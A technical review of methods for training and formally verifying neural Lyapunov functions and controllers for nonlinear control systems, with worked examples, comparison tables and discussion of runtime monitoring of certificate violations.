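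where N is a network, R is a matrix that also trains, ε is a small positive number and |·|₁ adds up absolute values. Both parts are zero at the origin. The first is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else because εI + RᵀR is positive definite. So V cannot collapse to zero, and the loss needs no terms for V(0) or for negative V. They also offer a quadratic version, V = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x.

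The controller has a similar form. Its output is M(x) − M(0) + u*, clipped to the input limits, where M is a network and u* is the input that holds the system at the target, the origin. The output at the origin is exactly u*, so the origin is always an equilibrium of the closed loop.

The network part of Yang and colleagues' V can still have extra valleys. PolarNet, the design of Zhong and colleagues, rules them out with V = |Ψ(x)|², where Ψ is a smooth, invertible map with Ψ(0) = 0. One can picture Ψ as bending and stretching the plane until the level sets of V become circles. It consists of layers that, in two dimensions, look like this:

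(y1, y2) → (y1, e^(s(y1)) y2 + t(y1)).

Here s and t are small networks, and t(0) = 0. Because y1 passes through unchanged, we can undo the layer by subtracting t(y1) and dividing by e^(s(y1)). The next layer swaps the two coordinates' roles. The gradient of V is 2JᵀΨ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of Ψ. J is invertible and Ψ is zero only at the origin, so the gradient is zero only there.

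Zhong and colleagues tested this on a system with two state variables. With an earlier form of V, training produced several valleys, and simulated trajectories moved downhill without reaching the origin. When they used PolarNet instead, the learned controller stabilised the system across the whole domain in simulation. They designed the experiment to provoke the failure, so it shows that false valleys can ruin training but not how often they do.

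Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare two other designs. One uses an *input convex neural network*, whose output is a convex function of the state, and adds a small positive term such as ε|x|². The other uses a *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network* (PLNet), defined as V = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Both designs also rule out local minima away from the origin. With the PLNet's usual settings, μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the farthest point on the boundary of a sublevel set is at most four times as far from the origin as the nearest.

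That restriction on shape seems to help. On a pendulum, the certified area inside the training box averaged 132 with the PLNet, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic V and 40 for an ordinary network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then checked successive rings outside the box without retraining, which raised the averages to 821, 324 and 194, respectively. In single runs, cutting ν from 16 to 1 increased the final area from 232 to 1,511.

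On a path-tracking vehicle, by contrast, the PLNet had only a small lead inside the training box, 13.6 to 12.1 for the quadratic, and after expansion the quadratic was ahead, 55.8 to 24.2. Both systems have just two state variables, and a quadratic V takes little compute to train, so it makes sense to try one first.

None of these forms guarantees that V decreases, because that also depends on the dynamics and the controller. The decrease condition therefore always has to be checked. In discrete time, the check must also show that the next state stays inside the box.

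Lu and colleagues come closest to building in the decrease condition, by computing the controller from V instead of training a separate network. With one input, V' = a + bu, as in Sontag's formula. Their controller is u = −a/b − q1 tanh(q2 b), with positive constants q1 and q2, so V' = −q1 b tanh(q2 b), which is never positive. But −a/b can be very large when b is close to zero, so they clip it to the input limits, and V may rise where the clipping takes effect. Training then reduces the one remaining Lyapunov term and a penalty on the clipping.

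Their function V = |N(x) − N(0)|² + k log(1 + (x1 + … + xn)²) is not guaranteed to be positive away from the origin, although they describe it as positive by construction. At the state (1, −1), the coordinates add up to zero and the second term vanishes, so V is positive there only if N(1, −1) differs from N(0). Squaring each coordinate before adding would fix this.

### Training V to mark the edge of the region

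The standard loss consists mostly of inequalities. It sets no particular value for V away from the equilibrium, and it doesn't indicate where the region of attraction ends. Zubov's theorem, introduced in the previous section, supplies both. Li and colleagues use a version with an explicit solution:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ |φ(t, x)|^p dt),

where φ(t, x) is again the trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral is the cost from Massera's formula, and tanh squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that W approaches 1 at the edge of the region. Where the integral is infinite, W is 1. For the scalar system x' = −x + x³, with a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²). This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99.

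Along trajectories, W satisfies

W' = −a(1 − W²)|x|^p.

Li and colleagues train their V to satisfy this equation. V = 0 is no longer a solution, because the left side would be 0 and the right side would be −a|x|^p. But V = 1 everywhere is a solution, so the loss also needs a term that keeps V small at the origin.

Another term trains V on values of W directly. Computing the integral in full would mean simulating every trajectory until it converged. Li and colleagues instead simulate for a short time T and use the network's own estimate for the rest:

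W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^T |φ(t, x)|^p dt + tanh⁻¹(W(φ(T, x)))).

Reinforcement learning uses the same device to estimate future reward. About 50 steps of 0.001 seconds are often enough.

The training states must come from both sides of the edge of the current estimated region. States outside it can shrink it towards the origin, while states inside give no signal to enlarge it. Random sampling doesn't provide this mix in higher dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly every random sample would have fallen outside it. Li and colleagues use gradients of V to find states in the sublevel set and others where V is close to 1.

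They also start training in a small box, then periodically simulate trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarge the box to contain the ones that converge. In a second stage, they search for states where V still rises and train on them, with penalties that keep V from changing much at the origin and at the edge of the box.

Both stages were necessary. On the cart with the pole, the first stage alone produced controllers that passed the simulation tests in every run, but no V that passed formal verification. Neither the second stage alone nor both stages with random sampling produced anything that passed the simulation tests. The full method passed formal verification in all five runs.

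The certified regions were much larger than those of earlier methods, but the evidence is weaker for larger systems. The table compares the regions' average volumes with the best earlier result.

| System | State variables | Volume, Li and colleagues | Best earlier volume | Check of the new result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | formal proof |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | formal proof |
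| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | search for counterexamples |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | simulated trajectories |

The paper's headline figure, a region about 150,000 times larger than the earlier method's, comes from the planar quadrotor. In six dimensions, that is a factor of about 7 along each axis. Much of the gain must come from letting the box grow, because the earlier method could not certify a region larger than its fixed box, which had a volume of about 5,400. No verifier has proved that V falls throughout the new region. For the 3D quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer searches often found states where the conditions fail.

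### Training on boxes instead of points

A V that falls at every state may still be hard to verify. A verifier splits the region into small boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation across each box. A box passes if its bound is zero or less. The bound is usually higher than the true maximum, so a box can fail even though it contains no counterexample.

In the scalar system from earlier, V = x² and V' = −2x² + 2x⁴. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.9, V' is at most about −0.31. But if we bound the two terms separately, we get an upper bound of −0.5 + 1.31 = 0.81, which is positive, so the check fails. Cutting the interval at 0.7 lowers the bound to −0.02 on the left half, which passes, and to 0.33 on the right half, which still fails. With two more cuts, at 0.8 and 0.85, the check passes on all four pieces. In many dimensions, the number of pieces can reach billions.

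*Certified training* puts these bounds into the loss, so it lowers the proved bound on the violation over each box rather than the violation at sampled states. Training can do this because the bound is a differentiable function of the weights. As a result, it favours networks for which the bounds are tight.

Shi and colleagues built the first such method for Lyapunov stability, CT-BaB. The training data are boxes that cover the region of interest. For each box, the loss includes the proved bound and, with a much smaller weight, the worst violation a quick search finds inside it. After each pass through the data, the program cuts in half every box that still fails, along whichever axis gives the lowest loss. When training ends, a separate verifier checks the result, starting from the boxes that training produced.

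The largest test system was a planar quadrotor that has to estimate its state from a lidar sensor, an arrangement called output feedback. The problem has two inputs and eight dimensions, four for the true state and four for the errors in the estimate. The networks have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and V is quadratic. During training, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million, of which 94% passed without further cuts. The final check went through 2.7 billion boxes.

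Shi and colleagues use the method of Yang and colleagues, which trains on counterexamples, as their baseline on both versions of the planar quadrotor.

| | Baseline, output feedback | CT-BaB, output feedback | Baseline, full state | CT-BaB, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Training time | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours | 8.1 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Verification time | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds |
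| Total time | 9.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Certified volume | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.29 | 54.39 |

With output feedback, verification took less than an eleventh of the time and covered a region 164 times larger. Total time fell only to about a third, because certified training is much slower. In the full-state version, total time rose slightly. On the larger problem, the verifier had to reuse the boxes from training. When it started from scratch on the same networks, it ran out of time after 12 hours.

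In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume extends about 1.9 times as far along each axis. The new region still fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues set out to cover. They note that their method, like earlier ones, has been limited to low-dimensional systems.

Limiting how steeply the networks can change also makes them easier to verify. Yang and colleagues encourage this by penalising large weights. Wei and colleagues use networks with a built-in limit on steepness for both V and the controller. They also derive bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives, which tighten the verifier's bounds and make the check much faster.

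### Systems that change and systems known only from data

A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so a controller and a V that suit a full tank may not suit a nearly empty one. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, give both networks the changing quantities as extra inputs. Call these q, and suppose that sensors measure them while the system runs. V(x, q) can now change even when the state stands still, so

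V' = ∇ₓV · f(x, π(x, q), q) + ∇_qV · q'.

The designer must supply limits on q and on its rate of change q'. Because V' is linear in q', its largest value occurs at a corner of the box of allowed rates, so the loss needs to be evaluated only at the corners, of which there are eight for three parameters. V has the form xᵀ(NNᵀ + εI)x, where the network N(x, q) outputs a vector. This makes V positive by construction, so training has to enforce only the decrease condition.

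Niloy and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with one changing parameter and a quadrotor with three. They report much larger regions than an older approach that works only with polynomials. However, they evaluate the results empirically, and training can stop while up to 1% of the searched states still violate the decrease condition.

The claimed region is the set of states where V is at or below a chosen level for every allowed q. Niloy and colleagues check this condition on a grid of q values, which for the quadrotor has 27 points, or three values per parameter. They argue that the grid is fine enough because the rate at which V changes with q is bounded, but whether three values are enough depends on how large that bound is.

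Other methods start without known equations. The iron-ball paper, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, first fits a model to measurements. It assumes the dynamics have the form x' = A Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. If the measurements are exact, varied enough and at least as numerous as the functions in Z, they determine A. For the cart, Z could be x1, x2 and u, and three sufficiently different measurements would be enough. The method then trains V and the controller together on the fitted model.

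With exact data and the right list of functions, the fitted model is the true system, so a proof for the model also holds for the system. With noisy data, many matrices A fit the measurements, and the paper requires V to decrease for all of them. If the list leaves out a function that matters, such as a friction term, the proof may not apply to the real machine.

Lu and colleagues do not need such a list because they train networks to predict the dynamics. To account for the prediction error, they strengthen the decrease condition to V' < −b, where b depends on the size of the error, the spacing of the samples and how steep V is. Choosing b requires some prior knowledge of the true dynamics. If b is fixed, the proof shows only that trajectories reach a neighbourhood of the target, as is also the case with a fixed bound on a disturbance.

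## Verifying the conditions over a whole region

Even if the training loss is zero, V can break its conditions between the sampled states. Suppose we sample the scalar system x' = −x + x³ at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and compare V = x² with

V = x² + 0.02 sin²(10πx).

The two functions have the same value and slope at all nine samples, so they have the same loss. But at x = 0.175 the second function has a slope of −0.28 and increases along the trajectory at a rate of 0.047. A finer grid would detect this ripple but miss a narrower one.

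To close the gap, a verifier needs a limit on how much V' can change between nearby states. It can usually derive one from the formulas for V, the controller and the dynamics. If the formula for the dynamics is unknown, the verifier can instead use an assumed limit on how sharply they change with the state.

### Solvers that search for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver for real arithmetic searches for real values that make a formula true. Here the formula describes a counterexample, a state in the region where V' ≥ 0. One such solver, dReal, covers the region with boxes, discards those where the formula cannot be true, and splits the rest. It can handle sines, exponentials and smooth neural networks.

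Exact answers are often impossible to compute for such formulas, so the user sets a tolerance δ. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the condition holds exactly. A result of "δ-satisfiable" means only that a counterexample exists when every constraint is loosened by δ. V may still be falling, but slowly, at the state dReal returns. For the cart, V' = −4|x|², so with δ = 0.001 any state within 0.016 of the origin could be returned as a false counterexample.

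Mixed-integer programming is exact for ReLU networks. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y = max(0, z) satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b),

where b is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In discrete time, if the dynamics are also piecewise linear, a solver can then find the state where V rises most. Either V does not rise there, which proves that it rises nowhere, or the solver has found the worst counterexample. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, although solvers can rule out many at once. The sines in a pendulum or quadrotor model don't fit this format unless someone approximates them.

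Sum-of-squares programming tries to write −V' as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) point out that rewriting a network's activation functions as polynomials enlarges the problem and can make the result conservative. Li and colleagues argue in their tutorial that all these methods tend to scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, which can work on thousands of boxes at once.

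### Linear bounds and splitting

The program in that tutorial, α,β-CROWN, replaces each nonlinear step of a calculation with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5, and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. The program can tune α to tighten the result, hence the first letter of its name. It substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the state. This gives a linear function of the state that bounds the whole expression and has its largest value over a box at a corner. The procedure takes about as much computation as a gradient.

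Linear bounds work better than plain ranges because they let terms cancel. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 0.5x − 0.9x is never above 0, but bounding each term separately by its range gives an upper bound of 0.5.

Li and colleagues use such bounds to check the discrete-time condition described earlier at every state x of a box D:

[V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ D] or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here ρ is the chosen level. If V is also zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, the states of D where V < ρ are certified to lie in the region of attraction.

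A system with one state variable can show how the check works. From state x, the next state is 2x + u, where the controller sets u = −1.5x and the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. Near the origin the next state is 0.5x. Above x = 2/3 the motor is at its limit and the next state is 2x − 1, so any state above 1 grows without bound. Take V = |x|, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let D be the interval from −2 to 2.

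On the piece from −0.5 to 0.5, V after one step is |0.5x|, and the best upper line for this is the constant 0.25. The best lower line for V = |x| is 0. The bound on V(next) − 0.9V is therefore 0.25, so the piece fails, although the true maximum is 0. Cutting the piece at 0 fixes this. On the right half |x| is x, so the lines match the functions exactly and the bound becomes 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x, which is never positive there. The left half passes in the same way.

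Further from the origin, each piece has to pass one of the two alternatives as a whole. Repeated halving of the range from 0 to 2 ends with seven pieces:

| Piece | Bound on V(next) − 0.9V | Smallest V | Alternative that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | V falls enough |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.175 | 0.5 | V falls enough |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | −0.038 | 0.75 | V falls enough |
| 0.875 to 0.906 | −0.003 | 0.875 | V falls enough |
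| 0.906 to 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.906 | V ≥ ρ |
| 0.938 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.938 | V ≥ ρ |
| 1 to 2 | 1.2 | 1 | V ≥ ρ |

V falls fast enough up to x = 0.909, and V ≥ ρ from x = 0.9 onwards. The halving can stop only once a cut lands between 0.9 and 0.909. Raising ρ to move the 0.9 boundary towards 0.909 would certify a slightly larger region, but the narrower gap would require more cuts.

With several state variables, the program also has to choose which side of a box to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually multiply each side's length by the slope of the linear bound along it, and cut the side with the largest product. If one side has length 1 and slope 4, and the other has length 2 and slope 1, this rule cuts the shorter side.

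α,β-CROWN first runs a quick gradient search for a counterexample, then tries to bound the whole box in one pass. If this yields neither a counterexample nor a proof, it starts *branch-and-bound*, the cycle of bounding and cutting described above. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. In continuous time the condition contains the gradient of V, so the program adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the expression and bounds them in the same way.

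### Checking one linear piece at a time

α,β-CROWN has to bound V and the dynamics together, and the errors in the two sets of bounds compound. If V is a ReLU network, a verifier can separate them. Wherever the same neurons are on, V is affine, which means that V = a · x + b with fixed a and b. The state space therefore breaks up into polygons, or polyhedra in higher dimensions, with one affine function on each. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, present a program that lists these pieces and checks them one at a time.

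An affine function on a piece takes its smallest value at a vertex, so the program checks positivity by evaluating V at the vertices. Suppose V = 2x1 + x2 on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). At the corners V is 0, 2 and 3, so it is positive on the triangle except at the origin. For the cart, V' = 2x2 + (−2x1 − x2) = x2 − 2x1, which is also linear. Its values at the corners are 0, −2 and −1, so V falls everywhere on the triangle except at the origin.

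With a neural controller or nonlinear physics, V' is not linear on a piece, so checking V' at the vertices is not enough. But the gradient of V is still constant there, so Hyperlyve only has to bound the dynamics. It does this with linear bounds and cuts, as α,β-CROWN does. Pieces rarely line up with the sides of a box, so it also solves small linear programs to keep the bounds from covering states outside the piece.

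Hyperlyve finds the pieces by starting in one and crossing each of its faces into the next. The pieces of a deeper layer lie inside those of the layer before, so separate processors can work in separate pieces without coordinating. On the largest test network, which has eight inputs, the program listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while two earlier tools failed to finish in an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speed-up of more than 150 times, which matches a comparison with the slower of the two tools on a network with about 40,000 pieces. The other tool took 44 times as long as Hyperlyve on that network but was faster on two small ones.

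The more important comparison is with programs that check V without listing its pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve on a 64-core processor and two general verifiers with a graphics processor, using the same valid Lyapunov functions for all three. The times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
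| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-joint robot arm, neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 |
| Epidemic on 6 nodes | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic on 7 to 10 nodes | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Ten state variables is a lot for this field, but the test favours Hyperlyve because every V in it is a small ReLU network from Hyperlyve's own training loop. The networks for the epidemic models have fewer than 260 pieces each. The robot arm is the more impressive case because its controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Training and checking a V for the arm took 53 minutes in total. Hyperlyve cannot yet train controllers, so all of them were fixed in advance.

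When a function is invalid, the program returns a counterexample from every piece that fails. In an early round on the Lorenz system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds, which gives the next round of training much more data than a single state would.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking positivity and checking decrease are both *co-NP-complete* problems. This means that a counterexample gives a short proof when a condition fails, but no short proof is known for every case where it holds. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. To show that checking decrease is hard, they start from a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a quadratic function is at or above zero anywhere in a polyhedron. They split the quadratic into terms, make each term one component of the dynamics, and choose a V whose slope is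 1 along every coordinate, so that V' equals the quadratic. Checking decrease is therefore hard even for quadratic dynamics on a single piece.

The theorem also requires that a counterexample is always quick to confirm. This is less certain when the dynamics contain sines or exponentials, because the counterexample may be a state with no short exact description. Even if the problem is hard in the worst case, verification can be fast on particular systems, as it was for the epidemic models.

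Hyperlyve's tests cover V(0) = 0, positivity and decrease, but not whether trajectories stay in the domain. Yarbrough and colleagues still describe the whole domain as certified. One of their test systems is x1' = −x1 + x1x2, x2' = −x2, on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the state (9, 9), x1 climbs to about 2,980 before it falls. The system converges from every state, but, as explained earlier, decrease on a box proves convergence only for trajectories that start in a sublevel set inside the box. The epidemic models don't have this problem, because their state variables are infection levels that the dynamics keep between 0 and 1.

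### Close to the equilibrium

In the limited-motor example, the check succeeded right up to the origin because V and the loop were both exactly linear on either side of it. Usually they are not. For example, if x' = −x + x³ and V = x², then V' = −2x² + 2x⁴. On the interval from 0 to r, the first term is at most 0 and the second is at most 2r⁴, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound on V' of 2r⁴, which is positive however small r is. If we halve a small interval, the right half passes but the left half has the same problem, so branch-and-bound never finishes.

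Rounding adds to the difficulty, because at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the origin the cart's V falls at a rate of only 4 × 10⁻¹².

Verifiers differ in how large a set they leave out around the equilibrium. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the radius of this set is about 10⁻² in LyZNet and 10⁻⁴ in Fossil, two tools that rely on dReal, and 10⁻⁶ in Hyperlyve. A small radius is easier to achieve with a piecewise affine V, because V' shrinks in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, whereas for a quadratic V it shrinks with the square of that distance.

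Another shortcut is to accept a small tolerance. In a code example from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, V passes if V(next) − 0.9V is below 10⁻⁶ throughout the box. V can then stop falling once it reaches 10⁻⁵, so this check, like one that leaves out a small set, proves only that the state gets close to the target.

The linear approximation of the closed loop can prove convergence to the target itself, and a bound on the approximation's error shows how far from the target the proof holds. Suppose a neural controller for the cart differs from −2x1 − x2 by at most K|x|². The linear part makes the cart's quadratic V fall at the rate 4|x|², and the difference can add at most 6.4K|x|³ to V'. So V' is negative everywhere within 0.62/K of the origin, except at the origin itself. With K = 10 this distance is 0.062, and the largest sublevel set within it contains every state within 0.038 of the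 origin.

The neural V then only has to show that the state gets that close to the target, and the quadratic V shows that it converges from there. This works if the controller is smooth at the target. A ReLU controller with a kink passing through the target has no single linear approximation at that point.

### Proofs from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Sometimes the dynamics are available only as a simulator or a machine that one can measure. Samples can still support a proof if we know a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two states x and y in the region. After measuring F at y, we know that at any other state x

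V'(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · F(y) + L |∇V(x)| |x − y|.

The first term is what V' would be if the system moved at x as it does at y, and the second allows for the largest possible difference. We choose V, so we know its gradient everywhere.

For the scalar system between −0.9 and 0.9, L = 1.43 is enough. A measurement at 0.5 gives F = −0.375, so with V = x² the bound is negative within 0.375/1.43 = 0.26 of that point, which proves that V falls at every state from 0.24 to 0.76. Two more measurements, at 0.2 and 0.8, extend the range from 0.07 up to 0.9. F is small near the origin, so each measurement there covers less, and no finite number of them can reach the origin itself.

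An earlier method for such systems spaced its samples evenly and needed 9 million for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) cut this to 488 by sampling densely only where the proof requires it. The program connects the samples into triangles, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. A triangle passes if, at every state in it, the bound from at least one corner is negative. If dReal finds a state where no corner's bound is negative, the program measures the system there. If V rises at that state, the program looks for another V. Otherwise, the new sample divides the triangle into smaller ones.

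The method also certified a neural path-following controller for a simple wheeled vehicle, using 9,825 samples. It failed on a pendulum whose neural controller reacts so sharply that L is around 10,000. The program stopped after 78,182 samples without a result, although a separate check that used the equations confirmed that V was valid.

The number of samples also grows quickly with the size of the region and the number of state variables. For one system with two state variables, it rose from 96 to 116,843 when the radius of the region went from 1 to 5, and at radius 10 it passed the limit of 500,000.

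The guarantee depends on L being a true upper limit. If L is estimated from data and the estimate is too low, the proof is invalid. The experimenter must also be able to put the system into any chosen state and measure F there exactly, which is easy with a simulator but may be expensive, dangerous or impossible with a real aircraft.

Harting and colleagues avoid the check by learning a model that is stable by design. They start with an arbitrary network for the dynamics and correct its motion along the gradient of a learned V, so that V always falls at a rate given by a version of Zubov's equation. The model's region of attraction is then exactly the set where V < 1. The proof covers the model, so applying it to the real system still requires a bound on the model's error.

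### The state of verification in 2026

An annual competition compares general neural network verifiers on the same problems and on equally priced hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

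One of the benchmarks, on Lyapunov stability, has 80 problems with six state variables. Each requires a proof that the stability conditions hold in a ring c1 < V(x) < c2, with less than half a minute available per problem on average. The network has only 275 parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest image classifier in the competition. But a stability proof has to cover a whole region of states, while the image problems typically concern small changes to one picture.

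The benchmark is easier than certifying a real quadrotor in two respects. It replaces the equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to the network rather than to the equations. The rings also leave out the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A separate benchmark of 12 problems covers safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables.

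Verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch programs that claim a proof where none exists. In earlier years, the rules allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so two programs could give opposite answers about the same property and both be marked correct. Now the state must meet the input constraints exactly. A counterexample where the network's output meets its constraints only to within 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a program that reported a proof.

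## What a rise along a trajectory shows

Before the machine runs, a verifier searches for states where V rises. Such states can also appear during operation, when V increases between two logged readings. An engineer then has to find the cause, which may not be the controller.

### Certificate violations and property violations

A *certificate violation* occurs when one of a certificate's conditions fails, for example when V' ≥ 0 at a state away from the target. It does not imply a *property violation*, which is a failure of the system itself, such as a collision.

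In practice, a controller can stay safe much more often than its barrier function meets the condition on its rate of change. Yu and colleagues tested a learned drone controller that stayed out of the unsafe set 94% of the time, although its barrier function met this condition only 45% of the time. Their ship controller was safe almost all the time, and its barrier function also violated the condition much more often than the ship became unsafe.

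A finite run can refute safety but not convergence. Convergence means that for every distance ε > 0 there is a time after which the state stays within ε of the target. To refute it, we would have to show that, for some ε, the state is more than ε away at arbitrarily late times. A run that stops at time T cannot show this, because the system might still converge after T, however far the state has strayed and however often V has risen. A finite run also cannot refute stability in the ε-δ sense, because the required δ may be smaller than the distance from the target at which the run began.

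A run can refute convergence only if we also know something about how the state moves after the run ends. In a loop x' = F(x) with a single state variable, a state that moves away from the target can never return, because it would have to pass back through a point where the motion is outward. With two state variables, it can go around that point and return. The cart, for example, moves away from the origin every time it overshoots, but it still converges. A rise in V is therefore evidence against the certificate, but not by itself evidence against the controller.

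Engineers can avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline, since a single run can show that a system has missed it. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) trains certificates for such finite-time properties. Suppose V is at most 0 at every starting state and above −10 everywhere outside a goal set. If V falls by more than 0.1 at each step, the state reaches the goal set within 100 steps.

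### Two rises with different causes

Take the cart again, with x1' = x2 and x2' = −2 x1 − x2, and try the simplest candidate, V = x1² + x2². Then

V' = 2 x1 x2 + 2 x2(−2 x1 − x2) = −2 x1 x2 − 2 x2².

At the state (1, −0.5) this is +0.5. The cart is rolling towards the target there and picking up speed, so x1² falls at a rate of 1 while x2² rises at a rate of 1.5. V climbs from 1.25 to 1.33 over the next 0.27 time units and then falls, and it rises again briefly in every later swing. Yet the eigenvalues prove that the cart converges from every start. The earlier function 7 x1² + 2 x1 x2 + 3 x2² also falls at (1, −0.5), at a rate of 5. The controller is fine and the new V is at fault. (The next section shows how to correct it.)

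In the scalar system x' = −x + x³ with V = x², V' is about +1.27 at x = 1.2. This state lies outside the region of attraction, and the trajectory from it reaches infinity after 0.59 time units. Trying another V would not help, because any V that met the conditions on a sublevel set containing 1.2 would prove that the trajectory from there converges, which is false.

In both cases a log would show the same thing, a positive V'.

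### Telling the faults apart

If the state converges under the present controller, as the cart's does, the problem is in V. If it doesn't converge, either the claimed region is too large or the controller is not good enough. Which it is depends on what the machine has to do, so no measurement can decide it. If the scalar system only ever starts between −0.9 and 0.9, we can withdraw the claim about 1.2 and keep everything else, but if it has to recover from 1.2, the controller must change. If the loop is x' = x³ + u with u = −x, switching to u = −2x moves the ends of the region of attraction to about −1.41 and 1.41, and V = x² then falls at 1.2.

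To find out whether a state converges, one can run the system, or a simulator, from that state. A finite run can confirm convergence if the state enters a set that another certificate already covers, such as the small ellipse around the target that a quadratic V certifies using the linear approximation. If the state settles somewhere else or keeps cycling, convergence looks unlikely, and the equations may prove that the state does not converge, for instance if x' is exactly zero at the resting point.

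Another test is to keep the controller and try a different V. In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) compared two candidates for the same neural controller of a pendulum. The quadratic V from the linear approximation violated the decrease condition over too large a region to be useful. The V they trained alongside the controller had a sublevel set in which only a few scattered states violated the condition. For a controller trained by another method, V still rose at some states, although every sampled run reached the upright position. Chang and Gao suggest that a better V may exist for that controller.

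Finding a better V proves that the controller is stable in the region V certifies, but failing to find one leaves the question open, because the search may have missed it. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify systems from data, makes the same point about barrier functions.

The levels at which V rises also show whether shrinking the region can remove the rises. In the scalar example, V = x² rises only at levels above 1, so a smaller region can exclude every rise. The cart's V = x1² + x2² rises at (1, −0.5), at (0.1, −0.05) and at every other positive multiple of that state. Every sublevel set contains some of these states, so shrinking the region cannot help and V has to change.

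### Estimating V' from two readings

If the dynamics are unknown, a runtime monitor cannot compute V' = ∇V · F. Yu and colleagues estimate it from two successive states:

estimated V' = (V(x_next) − V(x)) / Δ,

where Δ is the time between the readings. The monitor has to wait for the next reading before it can judge the current state. It raises an alarm if the estimate is zero or positive outside the goal set, and also if V is negative anywhere or differs from zero inside the goal set.

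The estimate can differ from the true V' at x by at most

ε = ½ Δ (ML + SK) S.

Here S is the highest speed |F| in the region, L is the Lipschitz constant of F, M is the largest slope |∇V|, and K is the Lipschitz constant of ∇V. Yu and colleagues give the bound for barrier functions, but it holds for V too. (They describe K as the constant of the certificate itself, whereas the derivation needs that of its gradient.)

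V' changes by at most ML + SK per unit of distance, where ML comes from the change in the motion and SK from the change in the slope of V. The state moves a distance of at most Ss in time s, so V' changes by at most (ML + SK)Ss. The estimate is the average of V' between the readings, and the average of s from 0 to Δ is ½Δ, so the estimate differs from V' at the first reading by at most ½(ML + SK)SΔ.

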